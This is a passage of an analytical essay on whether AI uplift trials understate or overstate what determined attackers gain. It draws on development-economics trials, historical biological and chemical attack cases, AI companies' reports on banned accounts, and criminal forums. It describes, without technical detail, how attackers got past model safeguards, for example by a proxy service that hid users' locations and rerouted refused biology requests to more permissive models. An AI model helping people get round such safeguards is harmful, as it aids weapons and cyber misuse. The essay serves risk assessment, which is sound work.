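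The slowdown METR measured is a poor guide to how much AI would help attackers. Its programmers knew their code extremely well, and intruders rarely know a target's software that well. The programmers also had to satisfy demanding reviewers. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that autonomous agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. Those omissions would have been a serious fault in the projects METR studied, but a criminal may only need the code to work once.

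The programmers' refusal to work without AI is probably better evidence about new entrants than about committed attackers, because a would-be attacker with only a passing interest can give up as easily as someone paid by the hour can turn down a tedious job.

The 30% figure for software releases shouldn't be applied to attacks, because the obstacles are different. A new app needs people to choose it, whereas someone breaking into a computer network needs no one's consent, and a biological attack has physical steps that software doesn't. The more general finding, that most of a large gain at one step can disappear by the end, probably holds wherever later steps still depend on people. None of these experiments varied how hard people worked on the later steps, so they can't show how much of the lost gain a determined attacker could recover there.

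## Education, training and farming trials in which people adjusted their own effort

Economists who run trials of school grants, job training and new seeds have had to deal with participants who do less for themselves once they receive help, and with members of the control group who find help elsewhere. Their results are relevant to whether AI uplift trials set a minimum for what attackers gain, because a determined attacker without AI would also look for other ways to succeed.

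### A school grant that families came to expect

Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013), in *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores*, studied 200 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Half of them, chosen by lottery, received a grant of 125 rupees (about $3) per pupil in each of two years. Schools spent most of it on notebooks, workbooks and other materials, many of which parents could have bought themselves. In the first year, the grant came as a surprise some weeks into the school year, after most families had bought school supplies. In the second year, parents expected it.

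| | First year (surprise) | Second year (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Family spending on education | No significant change | Fell by 76% of the value of the grant |
| Estimated gain in test scores | 0.085 standard deviations | 0.02 standard deviations |

Schools bought much the same things in both years, but families behaved differently. The first year shows roughly what extra materials do when everything else stays the same. The second shows what the grant does after people adjust to it. In symbols, if T is the test score, w is what the school spends and z is what the family spends, then

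dT/dw = ∂T/∂w + (∂T/∂z)(dz/dw)

The first term on the right is the effect with family spending held fixed, and the second is the effect of the family's response. If a rupee of materials helps a child equally whoever spends it, the two partial derivatives are the same. Since dz/dw is −0.76, the effect after the family adjusts is then 24% of the effect with spending held fixed. That is 0.24 × 0.085, or about 0.02, which matches the estimate for the second year.

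The evidence for this match is weaker than it looks. The second-year estimate has a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.104, which includes the first-year gain, and some of that gain had probably faded by then. The fall in family spending is much better established. The data rule out an offset of less than about half the grant and are compatible with a full offset.

A second test comes from Zambia, where the government gave every school a fixed grant of $600 to $650, so small schools got more per pupil. The scheme was well publicised, and Das and colleagues found that pupils in schools with more money per head made no larger gains. Among families surveyed near 34 remote schools, lower household spending almost completely offset the differences in the grant. Fewer than a quarter of schools also received very unpredictable funding from district officials, and their pupils gained about 0.10 standard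 deviations more than others. Neither kind of funding was randomised, although the schools that received the unpredictable grants looked similar to those that didn't.

In India, the grant's effect on test scores seems to have shrunk from 0.085 in the first year once families had more time to plan. Families used their money better by their own standards, because they could spend what they saved on other things they wanted. A researcher who had seen only the first year might have called 0.085 a minimum, because more time to plan would be expected to help families make better use of the grant.

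An attacker with a single aim might not behave like those families. Suppose AI does 100 hours of his background reading. If he takes 76 of those hours off, he gains only 24 hours of progress, but if he spends all 100 on another part of the attack, he keeps the full benefit. The first-year effect is the better analogy for someone this committed, because his total effort stays the same.

Families in the comparison schools spent an average of 454 rupees per child in the second year, so the grant added to a fairly large existing supply. An uplift trial lasting a few hours is more like giving notebooks to children who have none. Even the better analogy therefore holds only if the same help is worth as much to someone who is well supplied.

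### When people can't replace the help themselves

Other trials in Andhra Pradesh gave schools an extra contract teacher or paid teachers according to their results. In both, the effect was larger after two years than after one, the opposite of the pattern with the grant. Das and colleagues point out that parents who can't read can still buy a notebook, but can't easily do a teacher's job. So whether more time to adjust shrinks an effect depends on whether people can supply the same thing themselves.

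AI can provide either kind of help. Finding a published document is like buying a notebook, because a patient person can do it without AI. Explaining why an experiment failed may be more like teaching, at least for someone who has nobody to ask. A trial's overall uplift figure combines the two, but an attacker with plenty of time is likely to gain only from the second.

People can also cut back only on what they already have. In the comparison schools, only 12% of families spent less than the value of the grant, so nearly all families could have offset it in full. The grant's effect didn't vary with how well off families were. An attacker with no teacher, colleagues or useful books can't cut back on them when he gets AI, so cutting back would reduce his gain from AI less than it reduced the families' gain from the grant.

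Interviews after the Indian programme ended showed that, about two months into the school year, most parents had still not bought the materials they thought the school would provide. People who expect help and don't get it can be worse off for a while than people who never expected it. This could also happen in the control group of an AI trial. A student who uses a chatbot every day and is assigned to that group loses a tool that many of his habits depend on, and he may do worse in the first few weeks than someone used to working without one. If so, the trial would overstate the gain for an attacker who had spent months learning to manage without AI.

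### Control groups that found help elsewhere

In job training trials, people in the control group could often find another course. *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed a large American trial of classroom training with this in mind. About 40% of the people offered training dropped out, and GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, noted that many in the control group got some training from other sources.

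A simplified example shows what this does to the result. Suppose training raises earnings by $1,000 a year wherever people get it. If 60% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group complete a course (the second figure is invented), the trial will show a gain of

(0.60 − 0.30) × $1,000 = $300

The $300 is a correct estimate of what the offer of a place adds, given the other courses available, but a bad estimate of what training does for someone who would otherwise have had none. Heckman and colleagues warn against concluding that a service doesn't work because a programme failed to beat close substitutes. After they allowed for dropout and substitution, the training looked substantially better than in the raw comparison, though this adjustment required assumptions beyond randomisation.

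Both biases can occur in uplift trials. The equivalent of dropping out is having AI but barely using it. An attacker who used it fully would gain more than these participants did, which supports treating the trial results as a minimum. Substitution usually counts against treating them that way, because organisers often block other help that an attacker could use, as they blocked email and forum posts in the laboratory trial.

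Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, examined the same problem in Head Start, the largest early childhood education programme in the United States. Roughly a third of its participants would otherwise have attended a competing preschool. The average effect of attending is therefore about

⅔ × (gain over home care) + ⅓ × (gain over another preschool)

If Head Start raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations compared with home care and by nothing compared with other preschools, the average would be 0.2 (again, these effects are invented). That average would understate the gain for families who would otherwise have kept their child at home and overstate it for the rest.

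The same reasoning applies to attackers. The figures in the next table are invented. In this example, AI gives anyone a 50% chance of success, and each attacker uses AI or the best alternative, whichever works better.

| Best alternative to AI | Success without AI | Success with AI available | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily restricted internet | 5% | 50% | 45 points |
| Ordinary internet (as in the trial) | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
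| A knowledgeable friend | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| A skilled accomplice | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The trial's 30-point gain is a minimum for the attacker with restricted internet, but not for those with a friend or an accomplice. This difference would arise even if all of them worked equally hard. The table leaves out the possibility that AI and a skilled person together might do better than either alone. Even the attacker with an accomplice would then gain something, which would support treating the trial's result as a minimum.

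Success rates also leave out what people save by switching. When a child moves to Head Start from another publicly funded preschool, the public spends less on the other preschool. Kline and Walters found that counting these savings raised the programme's estimated benefits well above its costs under a wide range of assumptions. The attacker with a skilled accomplice might likewise save a good deal by using AI for some of the work, because he could pay the accomplice less or do without one who might betray him. His uplift in success would still be zero, but some people might attempt an attack only because they no longer needed an accomplice.

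An anti-poverty programme in southern India gave very poor households what they needed to start a new livelihood. *Substitution Bias and External Validity*, by Morduch, Ravi and Bauchet, found no statistically significant lasting effect on income, consumption or assets, because earnings from the new livelihood replaced earnings from wage labour. A very similar programme made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where wage work was a less attractive option. That larger effect would have been far too high a minimum for southern India, although the southern Indian result would have been a valid minimum for the other place. Applying either result elsewhere requires knowing what other work is available there.

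### Farmers who knew which seed they had

In most uplift trials, participants know whether they have AI. A farming experiment in Tanzania tested how much this knowledge can matter. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, randomly divided 583 farming households into four groups and gave them cowpea seed. Two groups knew whether they had a modern or a traditional variety (an open trial). In the other two, neither the farmers nor the staff they dealt with knew (a double-blind trial). The researchers dusted both kinds of seed with the same purple powder to make them look alike, and 96% of farmers in the blind trial said they couldn't tell which they had.

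In the open trial, farmers with modern seed harvested much more than those with traditional seed. In the blind trial, farmers who didn't know which seed they had harvested as much as those who knew they had modern seed. Only the farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested less. They had planted it on smaller plots, but that explained little of the gap, and most of it came from behaviour that the survey hadn't recorded.

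Bulte and colleagues use a simple model to show what each kind of trial measures. A farmer's harvest is

Y = α + Tτ + Bb + Iτb

plus chance. Here τ is 1 for modern seed and 0 for traditional. Effort, b, runs from 0 for someone who knows the seed is traditional to 1 for someone who knows it is modern. T is what modern seed adds directly, B is what extra effort adds with either seed, and I is the further gain from combining extra effort with modern seed.

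An open trial of modern seed measures T + B + I, where T is the effect of the seed alone, B is the effect of full effort alone, and I is their interaction. A farmer who would work at full effort with either seed gains only T + I, so the open trial overstates his gain if B is positive. In a blind trial everyone makes the same intermediate effort, b*, so the result is T + (b* × I). This understates his gain if effort and modern seed are complements. Under these assumptions, the blind result is a lower bound on his gain and the open result is an upper bound.

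A determined attacker is like the farmer who works at full effort either way, so B corresponds to the part of a trial's uplift that comes from AI changing how hard volunteers work. The first published interpretation of the cowpea results is an extreme case, in which the whole apparent benefit of modern seed comes from farmers' behaviour.

That reading may be wrong, though. Some farmers harvested no cowpeas, and a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog recalculated the averages with their harvests counted as zero.

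| | Modern seed | Traditional seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers knew which seed they had | 4.6 kg | 3.52 kg | 1.08 kg |
| Farmers did not know | 4.2 kg | 3.51 kg | 0.69 kg |

The two groups with traditional seed now have almost the same harvest, so B is close to zero in the model. Farmers with modern seed did better when they knew they had it, as expected if effort makes good seed more productive. On these figures, the open trial's 1.08 kg is about right for a fully committed farmer, and the blind trial understates his gain.

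Whether to count people who had nothing to harvest as zero depends on why they had nothing. If they neglected the crop because they thought the seed was poor, zero is the right figure, and leaving them out hides part of the effect. If they lost the crop for unrelated reasons, counting them as zero adds noise. The 0.4 kg gap between the groups with modern seed could also be due to chance. I wouldn't rely on the experiment to show that behaviour explains everything, or that effort and good seed are complements.

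It does show how much a result can depend on how the analysis handles people who don't finish. Uplift trials face the same choice about participants who stop coming or never attempt a task. Neither calculation is quite right for a determined attacker, who wouldn't have given up.

A fully blind trial of AI access isn't possible, since people can tell whether they have a chatbot. Bulte and colleagues describe a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo that came close with another device, by giving some households a placebo water filter. The real filter made the water cleaner, but did not protect people from diarrhoea significantly better than the placebo did. An uplift trial could give everyone a chatbot, half with a strong model and half with a weak one, and tell only some participants which they had. If the strong model's advantage were much larger among those who knew, expectations would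 account for part of that advantage. Participants who weren't told might still soon recognise a weak model by its mistakes.

### Keen participants who gained more

Motivated people often do better in trials, but not necessarily because the treatment did more for them. Bulte and colleagues quote an example from Malani (2006) in which a patient who is optimistic about a cholesterol treatment also exercises more. Some of his improvement comes from the exercise, which would have helped him even without the treatment. To find out whether motivated people gain more from the treatment, researchers have to compare treated and untreated people who are equally motivated.

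In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) analysed 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households, of programmes that the American company Opower ran with utilities to encourage households to use less energy. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Each trial had its own control group, so the stronger response reflects a larger effect of the programme, not just a difference in how much energy people used.

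Among these trials, the household energy-saving programme gives the best support for the view that uplift trials set a minimum for what attackers gain. If keener households gain more from the programme, then perhaps keener attackers gain more from AI. But the programme works only if households act on it. AI advice also depends on the user's effort, while an agent that does the whole job does not, so the support is stronger for chatbots than for agents.

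In the same data, predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the effect at the next 101, even though Allcott had detailed information on the households. Utilities had started in greener areas and with customers who used a lot of energy, so the effect fell as they extended the programme more widely. The first ten results were therefore not a minimum for later sites, though each result could still have been accurate for its own participants.

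Early uplift trials may also attract people who are unusually interested in AI, and researchers may choose tasks on which they expect it to help. Both would make the measured uplift too high for an attacker who distrusts chatbots or faces a task that AI does badly. Selection can also make it too low, as in METR's second trial, where programmers who relied heavily on AI stayed away. More trials of the same kind wouldn't settle which bias is larger. Allcott notes that predictions can remain systematically wrong "even after many replications", and ten more trials with student volunteers would still provide little evidence about people who never volunteer.

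### Where attackers differ from families and farmers

No one in these trials was hostile or hiding. Parents could replace a school's notebooks at the nearest shop, and jobseekers could openly apply for another course. An attacker who has to stay hidden may have fewer alternatives than his money and contacts suggest, so the 76% offset in India shouldn't be used to estimate how much of AI's help he could replace.

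The families also had many other uses for their money, and spent only about $10 a year per child on education. A person who has organised his life around an attack may already be making every effort he can think of. If he lost AI, he would be less able to compensate by trying harder, so his loss would be larger than a casual participant's. He may equally have tried enough other routes to find one that worked, which would make his loss smaller.

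In the school and cowpea trials, nobody was trying to make the participants fail. Attackers face model safeguards and defenders, and a trial without these can't measure whether AI helps attackers get around them.

Substitution is also harder to detect among attackers. Das and colleagues found it by asking families what they had spent before the grant, in the year it came as a surprise, and once they expected it. Attackers don't answer surveys about their hours and expenses, so researchers have to use the cases that investigators have uncovered to work out what attackers would have done without AI.

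## Evidence from real attackers, before and since AI

If AI mainly replaces effort, trials overstate what determined attackers gain. This assumes that attackers without AI would put in that effort themselves, and that it would be enough. For biological weapons, the cases that can test these assumptions predate AI. Newer records from AI companies and criminal forums show how attackers use AI, but not how well they would have done without it.

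### A well-funded programme that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) studied the cult in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drawing on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project. Bleek summarises their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive non-state one discovered so far.

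By 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology. Cult members worked on biological weapons on and off from 1990 to 1993 and released material several times. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

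The cult's failure is evidence against the assumption that effort would have been enough. If a group with its resources still had almost no chance of success, its extra effort had not brought it much closer to success than a novice control group would get. In that case, its effort would not have reduced what it could gain from AI, so the uplift measured in a trial of an equally hard task could be a valid minimum for the group.

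One group's failure can't establish this, though. A group with an even chance of success in each of two independent programmes would fail at both a quarter of the time. The cult's effort was also poor. Bleek blames its bungling as much as the difficulty of the work, and describes short attention spans and little interest in technical problems. The cult released one product even though its own tests had shown no effect. In late 1990 it dismantled its facilities because it feared a police raid, and did not resume serious biological work until 1992. A more careful group might have succeeded with the same money, or got further and failed at a later stage.

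Later stages matter because Bleek thinks the cult faced several separate obstacles to a successful attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 20% chance of getting past each of four obstacles. Its overall chance is 0.16%. AI that removed one obstacle would raise this to only 0.8%, while AI that removed three would raise it to 20%. So a group with a low chance of success without AI could still gain a lot from it, but only if the AI helps with most of the obstacles.

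The same cult did make sarin. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making chemical weapons can "follow the recipe". The cult's money and commitment were enough for a chemical weapon but not a biological one, which suggests that whether trials set a minimum depends on the task as well as the attacker.

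The cult pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and eventually in place of them. An attacker who fails with one weapon may turn to another. If AI had made the biological attack work, its effect on total harm would have been the difference in harm between that attack and the chemical attack the cult carried out instead. An uplift trial that tests a single task doesn't account for this alternative.

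### An insider, and a man who taught himself

Bleek knows of only one other non-state effort to make and spread an aerosolised biological weapon, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. According to the Justice Department, the letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, and Bruce Ivins planned and carried out the attacks alone. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* identifies Ivins as a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute. He died in 2008 as investigators were closing in on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, so the case against him was never tried in court.

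If the attribution is right, Ivins's chance of success was probably near its maximum even without AI, so AI could have added little. But one success isn't enough to estimate how often people with his training would succeed. His skill also came from a career in microbiology, not from extra hours spent on the attack, so the case doesn't show that a persistent outsider could have done the same.

The best historical example of persistence replacing training is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no formal scientific training. He learned what he needed from the internet, worked through repeated failures, and built a working bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post, discusses a RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey that opens with his case. Brent and McKelvey argue that building the bomb was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal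 viruses. If so, a person as persistent as Breivik might be able to learn those manipulations without AI, and AI would mostly save him time.

The comparison is debatable because living organisms can fail in ways that chemicals don't. Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek says no evidence has emerged that he obtained an agent or the ability to produce one. He may have found this too difficult, or he may never have seriously tried.

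These cases can't show how many would-be attackers are persistent. They are well known because the people involved kept going. Someone who loses interest after a week rarely comes to anyone's attention, and when police stop a plot early, nobody learns whether the plotter would have given up. If most people who consider an attack are as easily discouraged as paid volunteers, the substitution argument applies to only a few of them, though those few could still account for most of the danger. For the rest, AI's effect on motivation is part of the real uplift, because it may determine whether they continue.

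### Can practice replace laboratory experience?

Researchers often attribute failures like Aum Shinrikyo's to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. They disagree about how much of it an attacker could acquire through practice.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think that some dangerous outcomes don't require it. They add that basic laboratory skills are not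 rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view. She argues that teams and organisations hold some of the necessary knowledge, so no individual can have all of it. Her main example is a Soviet weapons facility that received samples and detailed instructions from the institute that had designed the weapon. The facility still took five years to produce the weapon and needed the designers to come and work alongside its staff. She says secret programmes learn especially slowly because they organise work to avoid detection.

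The two sides are partly discussing different goals. A Soviet facility had to produce a weapon on a large scale, which may be much harder than what a small group would attempt. Degree counts show that many people learn basic skills in classrooms and supervised laboratories, but they don't show that someone working secretly could learn them as quickly. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits both views, since most of the control group learned to grow cells but very few completed all three core tasks.

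For uplift, it matters what the main barrier is and whether AI can remove it.

| Main barrier | Persistent attacker without AI | Uplift in a trial of basic laboratory skills |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills that come with practice | Gets past it in weeks or months | Too high for this attacker |
| Judgement or teamwork that AI can't supply | Stays stuck | Too high, because the attack still fails |
| Judgement that AI can supply | Stays stuck | May be too low |

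The first row is closest to the position of Jia and colleagues. In their view, people may underestimate the danger from a persistent beginner, but AI would add less to that beginner's chance of success than a short trial suggests. Their article doesn't estimate the effect of AI. The second row is closest to the position of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that beginners can't tell when AI advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't provide hands-on skill or the ability to adapt a procedure to local conditions.

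The trials most plausibly set a minimum in the third row, where effort alone doesn't solve the problem but AI does. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled novices in the laboratory trial, so AI may now supply some of the judgement it couldn't in 2025, which would move that judgement from the second row to the third. Teamwork and physical skill are less likely to have moved.

### What banned accounts reveal

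Since AI became widely available, AI companies have been able to observe some of the attackers who use it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

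This small difference doesn't establish that AI gives beginners much of an expert's range, because both numbers describe people who had AI. To use invented figures for unaided performance, if the beginners would have used 4 techniques without AI and the experts 18, the beginners gained 12 and the experts 2. If the beginners would have used 14 and the experts 10, the gains were 2 and 10. The published averages fit both possibilities.

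The number of techniques is also a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a state-sponsored espionage operation that used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several accounts with low risk scores used more techniques. The espionage operation differed in that Claude carried out much of the attack by itself, moving from one stage to the next.

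Two features of the method may have made beginners and experts look more alike. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so a beginner whose AI chose good tools could have looked skilled. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably left out many beginners who tried one or two things and gave up.

They found that skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, or about 8% of the variation), and they conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a user might get. But the risk score adds up the user's apparent intent, the model's ability to help with the request, and the actual or potential damage. It doesn't subtract what the user could have done without AI, so a professional who would have completed the attack anyway can score highly while gaining very little.

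The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Detection can also distort the apparent mix of attackers. Suppose 300 beginners and 100 experts misuse a model, and the company catches half of the beginners but only a tenth of the experts. Beginners would make up 94% of the banned accounts, although they are 75% of the attackers. The true detection rates are unknown because nobody can count the attackers a company has missed.

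Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) tries to assess uplift directly. It defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It says that individuals and small groups attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The investigators are experienced and may well be right, but they had no comparison group and relied on their knowledge of past attacks to estimate what attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

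One of these cases shows how AI can be both a substitute and a complement in the same project. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided weapons. When a test launch apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Hired engineers might have done the software work instead, but help diagnosing the failure could have made the group's next attempt more productive, which would increase uplift for people who keep trying. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, so the case shows what the group used AI for but not how much difference it made.

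### What criminals tell each other

AI companies can see how people use their models, but not who tried AI and went back to older methods. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for these people on underground forums. The researchers collected 97,895 threads that matched a broad list of AI-related terms and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They sorted the threads by topic with software and read about 3,200 of them closely.

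They found little sign that AI made up for beginners' lack of skill. People who could already program used it to save time on routine coding, much as they had used web searches and reference sheets before. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the AI's code was broken, and it was less useful to them than scripts other people had already written. AI made more difference to spam, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

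Ready-made scripts are a close substitute for AI help, as other preschools were for Head Start. A beginner who knows where to find such scripts may gain less from a chatbot than novices did in RAND's hacking trial. Beginners may also have people to ask. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued other hackers' company as well as their knowledge, and had little interest in learning from a chatbot instead.

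Safeguards seem to have reduced uplift too. From late 2024, forum members complained that methods for getting around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. That could discourage casual users but only delay persistent ones, so safeguards may make the help attackers get from AI depend more on how much effort they put in.

The researchers later extended their collection to July 2026, when it held 175,290 threads, and read 575 of the newer ones. Many more forum members were now using Claude to write code, but beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. This is surprising, since an AI agent had solved all of RAND's hacking challenges from simple prompts in April 2026. The results may differ because the challenges ended once the agent had completed the attack, whereas forum members were trying to earn money. Many of them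 announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Forum posts are weak evidence about attackers who don't post. The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups and state hackers, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming this kind of crime, people would be selling tools and guides based on it, and they found almost none for sale. That is a reasonable argument about petty criminals, who sell each other nearly everything else, but a weak one about spies, who have no reason to sell their methods.

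Guru and colleagues describe unskilled users of banned accounts doing work that once required experts, while Hughes and colleagues describe unskilled forum users getting stuck. Both findings could be accurate despite seeming to conflict, because a company is more likely to detect and study people who have made progress with its model, while a forum also attracts people who need help or want to complain. Neither source shows how the same people would have done without AI.

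### When AI improves a step that wasn't holding attackers back

The forum members who finished their software but couldn't make money fit a broader argument in Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, which responds to predictions that AI's growing ability to find software vulnerabilities would cause a similar growth in attacks. Saxe argues that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, and that most of them are not held back by a lack of new vulnerabilities because they can already succeed with simple phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known vulnerabilities.

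In an invented example, a criminal gets into a target's network 90% of the time with familiar methods but makes money from only 20% of the break-ins, so he succeeds 18% of the time overall. AI that got him in every time would raise this to just 20%. A trial whose only task was a difficult break-in might find an uplift of 50 percentage points, which would be far too high as a minimum for what he gains.

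Saxe supports the argument by pointing to chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes, which are cheap and easy to use but, he thinks, have led to far fewer attacks than people predicted. A reader replied that reported losses to internet crime in the United States rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year. The reader also describes the growth as steady since 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain all of it. Nobody knows what the losses would have been without AI, so these figures don't show how much AI added to them.

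His argument is about most attackers, and he doesn't say which ones better vulnerability research would help. One possible example, described in Anthropic's September report, is a Chinese-speaking espionage group that had Claude search for vulnerabilities around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Finding vulnerabilities may have been a bottleneck for this group. But at least one member had worked for a security company, so the group might have found some of them without AI, only more slowly.

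More break-ins also don't always bring in more money. On the forums, people running automated schemes reported falling returns as competitors used the same tools and potential victims became more suspicious. A trial that counts successful attacks could therefore understate how many more attacks a persistent criminal carries out with AI and overstate how much more he earns from each.

### Scientists who kept working after they lost access

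The September report also contains five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered potentially dangerous. The users were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. It banned their accounts. Its filters had blocked the requests in the first case and restricted the researcher to weaker models in the second, but had let most of the work through in the other three. The filters aim mainly to keep beginners from getting help with known weapons, and much of this research could also have led to medicines or vaccines.

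These scientists are closer to the expert insider than to the volunteers in a trial. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical, such as analyzing data and planning studies. In the third, a user had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour. For people who already have training and a laboratory, help like this probably saves time more than it makes new research possible.

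That conclusion applies only to the help they received. Anthropic thinks its more capable models would have given the researcher in the second case substantially more uplift, so the limited effect may be partly due to the safeguards. The company also judged the uplift from the conversations alone, without comparing the researchers with similar scientists who had no AI. People who mean no harm can show how experts use AI, but not how an attacker with the same expertise would use it.

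In the first case, the scientists were using Claude through an unofficial service that hid their location and used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and changed the service to send biology requests to other, more permissive models. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so it could keep using them after a ban.

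Account bans come closer than anything else in these records to showing what attackers would do without AI. But an attacker who switches to another model still has AI, so his progress after a ban shows only how much one company's model adds over the next best one. If he continues at the same pace, the new model may be just as useful, or AI may never have helped him much. To tell which, investigators would have to follow his work before and after the ban, but the company can no longer see that work once it closes his account.

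## Using trial results in risk estimates and release decisions

To decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, a developer needs to estimate how much harm the model would add across everyone who might misuse it. An uplift trial supplies only part of that estimate, which also depends on how many attackers there are, how often and how long they try, and how much damage a successful attack does.

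### From one trial to expected harm

The usual calculation is

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

AI can change all four factors, but most trials measure only the chance of success. If AI raised each factor by 10%, expected harm would rise by 46%, because the increases multiply. A trial that correctly measured the 10% gain in success would miss most of that rise.

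*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a breakdown like this to nine types of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more from AI. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but the lack of a consistent pattern across attacker levels is a reason not to assume that uplift measured in one kind of person is a minimum for another.

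Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine attackers and attempts into a single number, N. With P for the chance of success and h for the harm per success, the harm that AI adds is

N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀

where 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. They filled this in for cyberattacks using their own illustrative figures, but found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to set a numerical threshold. So even a precise biology trial would leave most of the sum to guesswork.

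Neither calculation includes how long attackers persist. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do include it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. Safeguards aside, the yearly harm that an AI assistant adds is

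aD ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage per success. The chance of success after time t is p₁(t) with the assistant and p₀(t) without it, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to give. (The printed formula for the risk without AI uses the with-AI curve, apparently by mistake.)

The expression in square brackets is the uplift at effort t. The risk model therefore requires the uplift at every level of effort, weighted by how many attackers work that hard, but a trial measures it at only one level. Clymer and colleagues get the curves from expert judgement and tests of the AI model's capabilities, and they warn that these inputs are highly uncertain. Treating the trial result as a minimum avoids the problem by assuming that uplift is at least as large as the trial's figure for everyone who works harder than the participants.

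### A hundred would-be attackers

An invented population of 100 people who would attempt an attack shows what that shortcut can do. Ninety would each work on it for 32 hours, nine for 200 hours and one for 400. The example uses the earlier logistic curve, on which AI helps everyone as much as 30 extra hours of work would.

| Hours each person gives | People | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Added by AI |
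|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 100 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 3.1 |

Without AI, the ten most persistent people account for about 80% of the successes. But over half of the successes that AI adds come from the nine people who spend 200 hours, and almost none come from the most committed person.

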